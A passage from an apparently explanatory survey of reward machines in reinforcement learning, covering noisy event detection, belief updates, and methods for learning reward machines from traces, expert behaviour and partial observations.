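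Agents trained with ATLAS did far better than agents trained on random pairs of tasks and buildings, both on a large random sample of problems and on 150 hand-designed ones. But when the software built each task only from objects in the building, 83.4% of pairs were solvable and random training caught up, with both methods solving about 92% of the hand-designed problems. Choosing problems carefully therefore matters mainly when most random pairs are impossible.

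These results are for machines with a single path of up to five transitions. When the researchers trained agents on machines with several branches, solve rates on the hand-designed problems fell by about 35%. They used PPO throughout, so they did not test whether replaying steps, as CRM does, would help.

### Robots and language-model agents

*ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to generate reward machines and tests them on simulated robot-arm tasks, such as fitting a nut onto a peg and pushing a box with a stick. One agent received a reward only for finishing the task. Another also received rewards from the machine and, with more careful tuning, achieved a high success rate. The machine's rewards can also be combined with a standard exploration bonus. *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine* (2025) applies a related machine to robot grasping.

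*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) tackles the same problem on real robot arms without a reward machine. The arm has to fit a block with four holes onto four pegs. Each trial has four attempts in a row, so the cameras record similar views at different stages of progress. A neural network uses the history of the run to estimate how far the robot has got, and the robot learns from that estimate.

A reward machine could track the attempts with four ordinary states. But it would need a detector that recognises each completed insertion, and the block and pegs have to line up to within about a millimetre.

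*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds, in milliseconds, finite state machines from recorded runs of language-model agents. The machines record which steps directly follow which, and can be used to predict an agent's next step, predict failure and stop a run early. When used as a memory of past workflows, they beat an earlier method on all eight datasets. None of these uses involves training an agent on the machine's output.

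Allchin ran a small feasibility check with language models on the hidden-machine tasks. After fine-tuning, the models represented the machine state much less well on longer runs. On the tasks with three or more states, a measure of how well the state could be recovered (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.48–0.62 on 8-step runs to 0.13–0.25 on 24-step runs. In separate reinforcement learning experiments with seven machine states, five of six runs briefly came close to the best possible return and then fell back. Software that tracks the state outside the model might help with long runs, but Allchin did not test this.

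### Choosing a method

| Situation | Start with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from one stage of the task are useful in another | CRM | Best final policies in the grids, with the moving balls and on the lap task |
| Finishing each stage quickly also suits the next stage | HRM | Fastest on the straight run |
| There is time for only a little training | HRM | Usually ahead of CRM early on |
| The Q-values fit in a table | CRM with shaping | Shaping helped CRM in both grids |
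| The agent rarely reaches the first rewarding event | Rewards for real progress or, failing that, an exploration bonus | Invisible path |
| The simulator is fast and rewards are easy to find | The baseline, with more steps | Running times only; no direct test |
| The agent will face new machines | A policy that takes the whole machine as input | ATLAS, mainly on machines with a single path |

The 2022 experiments used small machines, so they are a weak guide for large ones. If CRM's running time keeps rising in proportion to the number of states, a grid task that takes the baseline 1.3 minutes would take CRM about 22 hours with 1,024 states. HRM would not solve this, because if those states track ten subtasks that can be done in any order, it would need 5,120 options, one for each edge between states.

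A designer could split such a task into smaller machines, or replay each step from a random sample of machine states instead of all of them. Sampling would reduce the computation but leave fewer training steps for each machine state.

Combining the two methods may also give both HRM's fast start and CRM's better final policy. CRM can learn from steps that another policy chose, so HRM could control the agent early in training while CRM learns from the same steps, and CRM could take over later. Toro Icarte and colleagues did not test this combination.

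## Detecting events that are noisy or have no detector

The training methods in the last three sections need a correct label for every step, and most of the experiments took these labels from a simulator. A robot has to get them from cameras and other sensors, and some will be wrong, as they were in *RM-VLM*. These mistakes matter more with a reward machine than with a Markovian reward, because the machine carries them into every later step.

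### How one false event spoils a run

Suppose the detector in the coffee task wrongly reports coffee while the agent is walking down a corridor. The reward machine moves from u0 to u1. No edge leads back, so the machine treats the agent as having coffee at every later step, and the agent goes to the office without any. With a Markovian reward, the same false report would affect only one step.

A missed event often does less harm. If the detector misses the coffee, the machine stays in u0 and the agent can step onto the cell again.

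Even a good detector will produce a false event sooner or later. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false event that moves the machine, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Over 500 steps, the chance is above 99%. To keep it at 10% over 100 steps, the detector could make such an error on only about one step in a thousand.

False reports are a particular problem for rare events. Parac and colleagues give the example of a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not the agent is on a coffee cell. Two of the grid's 108 cells have coffee. If the agent is equally likely to be on any cell, the sensor correctly detects coffee on 0.99 × 2/108 ≈ 1.8% of steps and gives a false alarm on 0.01 × 106/108 ≈ 1.0%. So when the sensor reports coffee, the agent is on a coffee cell only about 65% of the time.

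### A probability for each machine state

Instead of trusting or ignoring each report, the software can keep a belief, which is a probability for each machine state. After every step, it calculates the new belief b′ from the old belief b:

b′(u′) = the sum of b(u) × P(σ) over every u and σ for which δu(u, σ) = u′

Here P(σ) is the probability that exactly the events in σ happened at this step. The rule adds up the probabilities of all the ways the machine could have reached u′.

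For a machine with only u0 and u1 and a coffee edge between them, the rule is simple. If p is the probability of coffee at this step, then

b′(u1) = b(u1) + p × b(u0)

The next table follows an agent that passes three different cells.

| Step | Probability of coffee at this step | Belief in u0 | Belief in u1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.343 | 0.657 |
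| 3 | 0.02 | 0.336 | 0.664 |

The policy takes the belief as input instead of a single machine state. An agent that assigns a 66% chance to having coffee can then learn to visit another coffee machine before it goes to the office, if the detour is short enough.

### Why repeated errors mislead the belief

The rule treats every step as a separate chance for the event to happen, which makes the belief too high when the agent stays on one cell. In an example from Parac and colleagues, the agent reaches the coffee cell, gets a 65% reading, and then walks into the wall twice without moving. It gets the same reading each time, and the belief in u1 rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. The belief should have stayed at 0.65 because the agent learned nothing new.

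The rule also cannot use later evidence to correct an earlier belief. Suppose a blurred image suggests a 50% chance that the agent picked up coffee, and a clear image later shows that it did not. The belief in u1 should drop to 0, but the rule cannot lower it because the machine has no edge from u1 back to u0. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a case like this to prove that, when the agent cannot observe the full environment state, the rule's beliefs can be wrong even with an ideal event detector.

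The main example is a robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. It has an estimate of the chance that each cell holds gold. If it digs at a cell with a 30% chance, the rule gives a belief of 0.3 that the robot has gold. A second dig at the same cell raises this to 0.51, and k digs raise it to 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.97 after ten. But either every dig at that cell yields gold or none does, so the belief should stay at 0.3.

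The researchers compared three ways of tracking the machine state:

- **Thresholding** counts an event as true if its probability is at least 50% and runs the machine as usual.
- **Independent updating** is the rule above.
- **Temporal dependency modelling** (TDM) estimates the machine state directly from the whole history, usually with a recurrent neural network, so it can learn that a second look at the same cell is not new evidence.

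Agents trained with the two simpler methods learned to exploit the errors. With thresholding, the mining robot typically dug at a nearby pyrite cell with an estimated 60% chance of gold, then went straight to the depot. With independent updating, it dug at the same cells repeatedly. With TDM, it dug at several different cells, which does improve its chance of finding gold.

In a driving task, the agent's camera faced only forwards. With thresholding, the agent often reversed through a red light, because it couldn't see the light and the machine recorded no violation. In a cleaning task, the agent could check the chores only by entering the kitchen. With independent updating, it often waited in the foyer while its belief that all the chores were done grew stronger.

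In all four environments, TDM learned about as quickly as an agent with perfect labels and reached similar final rewards. An agent with memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them. The simpler methods did well in the fourth environment, where a robot car had to touch a pillar of a given colour. The detectors there were least certain at the edge of a pillar's range, and the agent could avoid the problem by driving closer.

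But TDM needs a lot of help during training. Outside the mining task, the researchers trained its networks on 2,000 runs per environment (between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps), labelled with the true events and machine states. In the driving and cleaning tasks, they also kept training the networks on the agent's own runs. For the mining task, they wrote the correction by hand, so that only the first dig at each cell changed the belief. All the agents received true rewards during training. Such training is practical in a simulator or where people can label recordings, and the finished agent needs no true labels. But a TDM network predicts the states of one machine, so a new task needs a new network.

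General event detectors are easier to reuse. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect events in images from the driving task, without task-specific training. Thresholding and independent updating tracked the machine state nearly as accurately with GPT-4o's answers as with a detector trained on true labels. The test used recorded runs, so it doesn't show whether an agent trained on those answers would find and exploit errors in them.

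### Learning the machine from noisy labels

Sometimes nobody has written the reward machine either. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which learns the machine and the policy together. It assumes one sensor per event, with known chances of missing the event and of reporting it falsely. It combines these chances with how often the event occurs to calculate the probability that the event happened at each step. The agent always knows when a run has ended and whether it succeeded.

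Prob-IRM works as follows:

1. Record the probability of every event at every step of a run.
2. Generate several possible traces by drawing each event at random with its recorded probability.
3. Give each distinct trace a penalty, which is larger if the trace came up more often.
4. Search for the machine with the lowest total cost, which is its size plus the penalties of the traces it gets wrong.
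5. Train the agent with its belief over that machine's states, using independent updating.
6. If the belief at the end of runs disagrees too much with the known outcomes, learn a new machine and restart the policy.

The penalties keep the machine from gaining an extra edge for every sensor error, because ignoring an error that appears in one sampled trace adds a smaller penalty than explaining it. By contrast, methods for clean labels typically look for a machine that fits every trace.

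The 2024 version rounded beliefs and stored Q-values in tables. Parać and colleagues tested it only in the office grid, where its agents usually did as well as agents with handwritten machines but fell behind on the harder tasks when the noise was high. The 2026 version uses neural networks trained with PPO, so it also works with continuous states. The researchers tested it at three noise levels, with 100%, 90% or 80% of a noisy sensor's detections correct. In the main tests, only the sensor for the task's first event was noisy. When the agent could start with either coffee or mail, both of those sensors were noisy.

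| Task | Prob-IRM | Learned machine that ignores noise | Memory network, no machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee; coffee and mail | matches a handwritten machine | good only without noise | fails |
| Visit A, B, C, D in order | good at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | good only without noise | fails |
| Touch three coloured balls in order | close to a handwritten machine | good only without noise | learns much more slowly |
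| Touch three balls in a partly free order | matches a handwritten machine | good only without noise | learns more slowly |
| Touch four balls in order | succeeds at all levels | fails even without noise | fails |

The last row is not a fair test of ignoring noise. Parac and colleagues think the other learning method ran out of time because their software gave it many conflicting traces at once.

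The noise levels are also milder than they sound, because on the map with two coffee cells, a sensor has to be right about 99.5% of the time for 80% of its detections to be correct. Agents still struggled with longer tasks. When all detections were 80% reliable, they did well at visiting up to three places in order, worse with four, and very badly with five. The search needs successful runs with no sensor errors to find the right machine, and such runs become exponentially rarer as the sequence gets longer.

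When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one. At each step, false readings moved a little probability into the handwritten machine's success state, and the software stopped the run once the estimated probability that the task had ended reached 50%. This probability grew more slowly with the learned machine, so fewer runs stopped too early. A machine that describes the task perfectly is therefore not always the best choice when sensors are noisy.

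Parac and colleagues acknowledge the problem with independent updating but report that it made little difference in their experiments. Those experiments mostly used simulated sensors with fixed error rates. When the researchers used trained classifiers as sensors, agents with learned machines and agents with handwritten ones both ended up with suboptimal policies. This may be partly because a fixed classifier makes the same mistake each time it sees the same cell.

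### Edges that test raw observations

Someone who has no event detector can write the test on the edge itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* replaces events with conditions on the environment state. An edge that would have needed the event "office" might instead have the condition

5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6

where x and y are the agent's coordinates. The conditions on the edges out of a machine state must not overlap, and together they must cover every possible observation.

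Writing these conditions by hand changes little, because the person puts the same knowledge into the machine instead of the detector. In the experiments, agents with handwritten symbolic machines got exactly the same results as agents with ordinary reward machines when both started from the same random seed.

The more useful version learns the conditions. The person supplies only a template, such as "each coordinate lies between two limits", and the number of conditions allowed per machine state. The software starts with a one-state machine and trains the agent on it. Whenever the machine's reward differs from the environment's, the software stores the run as a counterexample. A constraint solver then looks for limits, edges and rewards that reproduce every stored run, trying one machine state first, then two, and so on. Training restarts with the new machine.

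The paper proves that this process eventually finds a machine that gives the right rewards on every run that can occur, provided the template can express the right conditions and the agent keeps seeing every possible sequence of states. It tests the process on a larger office grid, a continuous version of that grid, and a car that had to climb the hill on its right, return to the valley and almost stop, then climb the hill on its left. Agents learned optimal policies in the grid and good but not optimal ones in the two continuous environments. In one continuous task, the learned limits for the first office were within about 0.002 of the true limits.

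The method still needs an environment that gives the correct reward, so something must already recognise success. The office task that produced those limits also gave separate rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for its three stages, so the software could use the rewards to identify where each stage ended. The template must also suit the observations. A template that sets limits on single values can describe an office by its coordinates, but not a cup of coffee by the brightness of its pixels. Noise would also be a problem, because the solver has to reproduce every stored reward exactly, including any wrong ones.

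### Learning what events mean from labelled runs

For images, a neural network can learn to detect events from examples. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict event labels, using a fixed set of recorded runs in which every step is labelled. A person can then write any reward machine that uses those events, and the agent trains on it with the network as its labelling function. The agent needs no further labels or rewards from outside.

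Rewards in such tasks may be too rare to find by chance, so the software also learns from the recorded runs how close each state is to making each event true, and to making it false. With n events, this takes 2n value functions. To estimate the value of a combined condition, it takes the smaller value for "and" and the larger for "or". The value of being in environment state s and machine state u is then roughly the largest value, over the edges out of u, of

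V(s) × (r + γv(u′))

where V(s) is the value of reaching the edge's condition from s, r is the edge's reward, and v(u′) is the value of the next machine state, calculated from the machine alone.

If an agent in the coffee task is three steps from the coffee and γ = 0.9, reaching the coffee has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. Since v(u1) is 1, the estimate is 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729. One step closer, the estimate is 0.81. The software uses these estimates as potentials for reward shaping, so the agent gets feedback on its way to the coffee as well as when it arrives. Taking the smaller value for "and" can be wrong, as with the blue ball and the red box in the earlier example of combined skills. Here the error can slow training but does not change which policy is best, because the estimates serve only as potentials.

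The researchers tested the method on images of a grid with coloured shapes and on a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. They recorded the grid runs using a random policy. For the robot, they steered the arm themselves and touched at most one box per run. The table shows returns under the true labels.

| Task | Average recorded run | Best recorded run | Trained agent | Trained without shaping |
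|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order | 0.04 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Repeat that sequence as often as possible | 0.04 | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 |
| Visit all six objects, in a partly fixed order | 0.00 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Visit three colours in order, avoiding triangles | −0.84 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Hold up the red box for as long as possible | 41.7 | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
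| Find the green box and lift it | 0.22 | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

The agent also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although no recorded run contained more than one. Potentials based only on the machine state worked well on some of the grid tasks but failed on all the robot tasks, where random movements almost never open a drawer or lift a box.

The researchers also trained networks on the same recorded runs to predict the rewards for whole tasks or to imitate successful behaviour. Both approaches did poorly on every task, even when the researchers chose the training targets with the test tasks in mind. On the robot tasks, agents trained on predicted rewards earned high predicted rewards but scored close to zero when judged by the true labels.

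An agent trained with Ground-Compose-Reinforce could exploit errors in the same way, since it also learns from a network's outputs. The high true returns suggest that this was not a serious problem in most of these tasks. A person still has to choose the events, collect runs in which each one happens, label the runs and write the machine. The experiments used a handwritten labelling function to label the runs, but a real robot without detectors would not have one.

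### Training the detector through the machine

DeepDFA, from Umili and colleagues, avoids labelling individual steps. It turns the machine into a layer of a neural network, so that an error in the final result can correct the event detector. Each event i has a matrix Tᵢ with a row for every current machine state and a column for every next one. An entry is 1 if the event moves the machine from the row's state to the column's state, and 0 otherwise. If the detector gives event i a probability of pᵢ, the new belief is

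b′ = b(p₁T₁ + p₂T₂ + …)

This is the belief update from earlier in the section, for a machine that reads one event at a time. The update uses only multiplication and addition, so standard neural network training can compute how a small change in each probability would change the predicted reward.

Suppose an untrained detector processes two images from a successful delivery. It gives the coffee image a 30% chance of showing coffee and the office image a 90% chance of showing the office. The predicted reward is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, but the true reward is 1, so training raises both probabilities. It raises the coffee estimate more, because a small increase there raises the predicted reward three times as much as the same increase in the office estimate.

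A person must supply the machine and the correct result for each run, but does not have to label the events at each step. Umili and colleagues tested DeepDFA on classifying sequences of images and on training agents with non-Markovian rewards. It did better than ordinary networks with memory, such as LSTMs, which did not have the machine's rules built in.

The results of whole runs do not always determine what each event means. In the coffee-and-mail task, a detector that always swaps coffee and mail would still predict every reward correctly, because the agent can fetch the two in either order. The swap is harmless in this task, but the same detector would fail with a reward machine that requires only coffee. A few labelled images of each would be enough to tell the two apart.

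## Learning the machine from traces

When the event detectors already work but the reward machine is unknown, the software has to learn the machine from traces that record the events and the reward at each step. It has to find a small machine that gives the same rewards as those recorded. DeepDFA addresses the opposite problem, in which the machine is known and the software learns what the events look like.

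### Two machines that fit the same traces

Suppose an agent in the office building has made three runs. Going to the coffee machine and then the office earned 1. Going only to the office earned 0, and so did going to the office and then the coffee machine. Leaving out steps with no events, at least two machines fit:

| Trace | Observed rewards | "Office after coffee" | "Office after any earlier event" |
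|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, office | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| office | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| office, coffee | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| office, office | not yet tried | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Both machines have two ordinary states, u0 and u1, and give a reward of 1 for reaching the office in u1. They differ in one edge. When the agent reaches the office in u0, the first machine stays in u0 and the second moves to u1. The trace "office, office" therefore earns 0 under the first machine and 1 under the second, so an observed reward of 0 rules out the second machine.

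Even then, the learner needs more traces. A third reward machine might return to u0 when the agent visits the coffee machine a second time, and only a trace such as "coffee, coffee, office" would rule it out.

A preference for small machines rules out those that merely memorise the data, though it does not settle the choice between the first two, which are the same size. The three traces have five different beginnings, counting the empty one. A machine with a separate state for each beginning reproduces every reward but gives no basis for predicting the reward of a new sequence. A machine with only two states has to treat many histories alike, so each observed reward also constrains its predictions for traces that nobody has tried. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the preference as a form of Occam's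 razor.

Some differences between machines never appear in the traces, however many the agent collects. Suppose the only way out of the office leads past the coffee machine, and the detector reports the office only on arrival. The agent can then never produce "office, office", so the first two machines give the same rewards on every trace that can occur. In a driving task, Xu and colleagues learned a machine that differed in form from the true one but agreed with it on every possible sequence of events.

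Finding the smallest machine is also computationally hard. Deciding whether any machine with at most k states fits a set of traces is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. If each step has one of nine possible inputs, as on the office grid, a two-state machine has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible sets of transitions, and a four-state machine has about 5 × 10²¹.

### Repairing the machine after a counterexample

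Xu and colleagues' method alternates between learning the machine and learning the policy, using the same loop as the learned symbolic machines in the previous section. The agent trains with QRM on a guessed machine until a trace's rewards differ from the machine's. The software then finds the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards of every such counterexample so far, and restarts policy training. It doesn't have to keep traces whose rewards the current machine already reproduces.

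To find the smallest machine, the software can write "a machine with k states fits these traces" as a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The software starts with k = 1 and increases k by one until the solver finds a solution, which gives a smallest machine.

SAT solvers become too slow on large problems, so the researchers also adapted a faster method called state merging. It starts with a machine that has a separate state for every beginning of a trace, then merges states, undoing any merge that produces a wrong reward. In the coffee example, merging "coffee" with the start fails because the next visit to the office would have to give a reward of both 1 and 0. Merging "office" with the start works, and also forces "office, coffee" to merge with "coffee". The resulting machine rewards "office after coffee". If the software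 had tried merging "office" with "coffee" first, it could have produced a machine that rewards "office after any earlier event".

None of the three traces shows what a second coffee does. The software sends the missing edge to an extra state with an arbitrary fixed reward. If that reward is 0, the first run of "coffee, coffee, office" becomes a counterexample, and the next machine has the corrected edge.

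Restarting the policy after every repair wastes training, so the researchers collect a batch of counterexamples before they look for a new machine. They also keep the Q-values of any old state that has an equivalent in the new machine, meaning a state that gives the same rewards for every future sequence of events.

Xu and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy, but only with very long runs. The required length is at least

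2^(|S| + 1) × (|U| + 1) − 1

steps, where |S| is the number of environment states and |U| the number of machine states. For the 108 cells of the office grid and a two-state machine, that is about 2 × 10³³ steps. The theorem also requires the smallest machine at every repair, which state merging does not guarantee.

In practice, much shorter runs and state merging were enough. With runs of 1,000 steps, agents learned optimal policies for four office tasks within 150,000 training steps. Ordinary Q-learning with a record of which events had happened so far and a hierarchical method each reached about 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000 steps. In the driving task, the new method needed 100,000 steps, while the other two still had near-zero reward after as many as two million. This gap is partly due to a weakness in the comparison, because the task rewards a car for stopping at intersections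 on ordinary roads but not on priority roads, and a record of which events have happened cannot show whether the car has broken that rule.

### Learning from successes, failures and unfinished runs

*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* uses the same kind of loop but treats the search as a problem in logic. Its method, ISA, needs to know only which events happened and how each run ended. It sorts traces into three kinds, and each rules out different mistakes:

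- **Successful traces** must end in the accepting state. On its own, the trace "coffee, office" also fits a machine that declares success as soon as the agent gets coffee, because a machine never leaves its accepting state.
- **Unfinished traces** must end in neither the accepting nor the rejecting state. A run that stops just after the coffee rules out that machine.
- **Failed traces** must end in the rejecting state. Without them, nothing shows that breaking a decoration ends the task.

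The software writes each trace as a list of facts, such as "coffee happened at step 2", and adds general rules for how a state machine moves between states. A program called ILASP then searches for conditions on the machine's edges that make every trace end in the right state. The conditions can be general, such as "coffee and not office", so the machine doesn't need a separate rule for every set of events.

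Many candidates are the same machine with its states renamed. For example, five intermediate states can be numbered in 120 ways. Extra constraints remove many of these duplicates, which speeds up the search.

ISA guarantees a machine with the fewest possible states. It assumes that the history of events is enough to determine whether a run is over and whether it succeeded. A person must also limit the number of edges between any two states. In the experiments, agents using ISA eventually earned about as much reward as agents with handwritten machines.

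The paper's minimal machine for the coffee task accepts a single step with both coffee and office as a complete delivery, whereas the handwritten machine requires two separate steps. No cell on the standard grid has both, so no trace from that grid can reveal the difference.

As the agent improves, its traces become less useful for finding mistakes in the machine. Parac and colleagues point out that an agent trained on a machine mostly follows near-optimal paths, so it may collect only successful traces along one route. Their method, which also handles noisy labels, therefore adds artificial traces generated from the current machine. These can preserve what the software has already learned, but the agent still has to explore to find edges that the current machine lacks.

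All methods that look for the smallest machine have trouble with long tasks. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that these methods scale poorly with the number of states, which is why learning a hierarchy of small machines can succeed where learning one large machine fails.

### When the agent cannot see everything

The smallest machine that matches the rewards can be useless if the agent sees only part of its environment. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021; extends a 2019 conference paper) gives an example with three rooms joined by a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the blue or the green room. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating the cookie, but sees only the room it is in.

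If "ate a cookie" is an event, a machine with one state reproduces every reward. But an agent in the hallway needs to remember whether it has pressed the button and which rooms it has checked. Four states are enough for this: no cookie, a cookie in the green or blue room but not known which, a cookie known to be in the green room, and a cookie known to be in the blue room.

This four-state machine is perfect in the sense introduced earlier, because it keeps everything from the history that helps with prediction. The researchers prove that the best policy for a perfect machine is also the best policy for the whole task, and that a perfect machine exists, given suitable events, whenever the agent has finitely many possible beliefs about the hidden state.

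To find such a machine, the software looks for one that narrows down which events can come next. For each machine state and current set of events, it lists every set of events that came next in the traces. It scores each step by the logarithm of the length of its list and looks for the machine with the lowest total.

Suppose the agent has pressed the button, found the blue room empty and returned to the hallway. With the four-state machine, four things can come next: the hallway again, the orange room, the blue room without a cookie, or the green room with one. The one-state machine also has to allow a cookie in the blue room and an empty green room. The penalty for this step is log 4 ≈ 1.39 with the four-state machine and log 6 ≈ 1.79 with the one-state machine.

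This search does not use the rewards. The software sets them afterwards, using the average observed reward for each machine state and set of events.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared four search methods on 120 problems, with ten minutes for each. Local search found the best result, or tied for it, on 85. It starts from a random machine, repeatedly makes the best single change to a transition, and restarts from another random machine when it gets stuck. A constraint solver was often better on small sets of traces. With a million recorded steps, local search took less than two and a half minutes on 62 processor cores, partly because the software removed consecutive repeats of the same events. In the cookie environment, this cut a million steps to about 49,000.

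The full method starts with 200,000 random steps and learns a first machine from them. Whenever the agent meets events that the machine's lists exclude, the software adds the trace and searches again for a better machine. If it finds one, training restarts.

Replaying a step from a different machine state can teach the agent something false. For example, the agent can't find a cookie in the green room when there is no cookie, so replaying that step from the "no cookie" state would mislead it. The method therefore replays a step only from states whose lists allow it.

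They tested the method in three environments with the same layout. Agents using it learned an optimal policy in the cookie task and came close in a task where a symbol shows the agent where to go. In the third task, which required finding two keys and opening two doors, agents with replay did much better than those without. Agents with neural-network memory, trained with A3C, ACER or PPO, made little progress on any task, even though the graphs showed their best result from at least 30 runs, compared with the median for the new method.

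The search can still miss a state that the agent needs. In one counterexample, a hidden force usually pushes the agent down when it tries to go up, and a button turns the force off. Pressing the button changes how likely the agent is to reach a cookie but not which events are possible, so the lists stay the same and give the search no basis for adding the state.

### Faster methods and smaller machines

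*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) separates the two kinds of memory. Its method learns a reward machine to predict rewards and a transition machine to predict the next observation. In the paper's example, an agent needs a key to enter a locked room, must visit a toilet there, and then gets a reward for sitting on a sofa elsewhere. The reward machine only has to record whether the agent has visited the toilet, and the transition machine records whether it has the key. The agent's policy uses the states of both machines.

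Splitting the memory can make the search much easier. If tracking the rewards takes ten states and tracking the observations takes another ten, a single machine might need 100 states, whereas the two machines need 20 in total.

Wu and colleagues learn both machines from a fixed set of traces by state merging. On a 4 by 4 grid, this took 3.9 seconds, while two earlier methods took about 5,500 and more than 6,000 seconds. One of those methods expressed the problem as a large set of equations, and the other fitted a probabilistic model. On a 5 by 5 grid, the new method took 56.1 seconds and the other two ran out of time. An agent using the learned machines also found the optimal policy on a 25 by 25 grid.

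This fast method makes the strong assumption that every action has a fixed result. The office tasks of Xu and colleagues do not meet it, because their robot sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. The comparison also does not show how much faster the method is than local search, which already handled a million steps in minutes.

| Method | What it needs | Machine it looks for | Reported time or data |
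|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Events, rewards and continued exploration | Smallest that matches the rewards, or a small one by merging | 150,000 training steps for the office tasks |
| ISA | Events and the outcome of each run | Fewest states that give every trace the right ending | Slows sharply as states are added |
| Toro Icarte and colleagues | Events, rewards and 200,000 random steps to start | At most ten states, chosen to predict events | Under 2.5 minutes for a million recorded steps |
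| Wu and colleagues | Fixed traces from a deterministic environment | Two small machines | 3.9 seconds on a 4 by 4 grid |

The figures come from different tasks and computers, so they give only a rough idea of which method is faster.

Noisy rewards cause problems for any method in which the machine must fit the traces exactly. If the same events earn 0.9 in one run and 1.1 in another, no reward machine can reproduce both. Even when no two traces conflict, the software may add states just to explain the noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a simple remedy of repeating each counterexample several times and averaging the rewards before looking for a machine. But this works only if the agent can reproduce a trace on demand, which is difficult when its actions have random results.

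### Working back from behaviour

Sometimes the rewards are missing too, and the only data are recordings of an expert doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. Standard methods assume a Markovian reward, so they cannot explain why an expert at (4,6) sometimes goes left and sometimes goes down.

*Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) first learns the machine's states and transitions from the expert's traces, using the event-prediction method above. It then adds the machine state to every step of the traces and learns the rewards. Each machine state has its own weight for every event, so "office" can have a large weight after coffee and zero weight before it. The software adjusts the weights until an agent trained on them visits each combination of observation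 and machine state about as often as the expert does.

The researchers compared their method with two standard ones in the office building. All three succeeded at the simple task of reaching marker D, but only the new method succeeded at the other four (delivering coffee, mail or both, and patrolling). The standard methods had no memory of earlier events, so the results show that memory is necessary for those four tasks, but not that a learned machine is the best kind of memory.

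The method requires a labelling function and access to the environment. It also assumes that the learned machine is perfect, but expert traces may not be varied enough to learn a perfect machine. For example, if the expert always fetches coffee first, no trace shows what happens after the label sequence "office, office".

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) instead searches for the reward machine that is most probable given the expert's behaviour. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) starts from videos of an expert doing a task, such as building a pyramid of blocks. It groups similar images into sub-goals and builds the machine from those, so nobody has to define the events first.

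*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows how to infer a reward machine from an agent's behaviour alone. If an agent acts differently in the same environment state after two different histories, the histories must have led to different machine states. For example, if the agent goes left at (4,6) before coffee and down after it, the machine must have at least two states. The software collects all such pairs of histories and uses a SAT solver to search for the smallest machine in which the two histories in each pair lead to different states.

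Two machines are policy-equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour after every history that can occur, so observing that behaviour cannot distinguish them. The original coffee machine and its two shaped versions are an example, because shaping changes the rewards but not the best policy.

Shehab and colleagues prove that their method finds a machine policy-equivalent to the true one if it has the agent's policy for all event histories up to a certain length. That length depends on the number of environment states and a limit on the number of machine states. The proof assumes that the environment is known and that the agent's policy is optimal but random enough to eventually try every route. A finite set of recordings gives only an estimate of the policy, and they leave open how many are enough.

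*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) infers a reward machine without seeing rewards, event labels or machine states. Its method needs less data because it selects which further behaviour to request.

### Inferring a player's goal in a physics game

People's goals are harder to infer because people sometimes miss what they aim for. Davidson and colleagues' 2025 study of goal inference used a two-dimensional game in which a player chooses the power and angle of a ball's launch. The ball can then hit bins, conveyor belts, magnets and portals.

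Participants invented a goal for each of five levels, described it in words and assigned points to different results. One goal gave 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for breaking a box. The participants then recorded at least six attempts and scored them. After exclusions, 394 goals remained. A language model translated each into a goal program, and the researchers checked the translations and corrected any errors.

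The test was to match a player's shots to the right goal among two to eight goals for the same level:

1. Simulate every possible shot. With 100 levels of power and 360 angles, there are 36,000.
2. Score each shot under each goal, using the interpreter.
3. Smooth the scores so that a near miss gets some credit.
4. Turn the scores for each goal into probabilities, with higher-scoring shots more likely.
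5. Multiply the probabilities of the player's shots under each goal, and choose the goal with the highest result.

A precise goal can explain a player's shots better than a loose one even if the shots satisfy both. To simplify, suppose players choose at random among the shots that score. If 300 possible shots land in the bin and 9,000 touch a conveyor belt, a shot that does both is 30 times as likely under the bin goal. Six such shots are 30⁶, or 729 million, times as likely under the bin goal.

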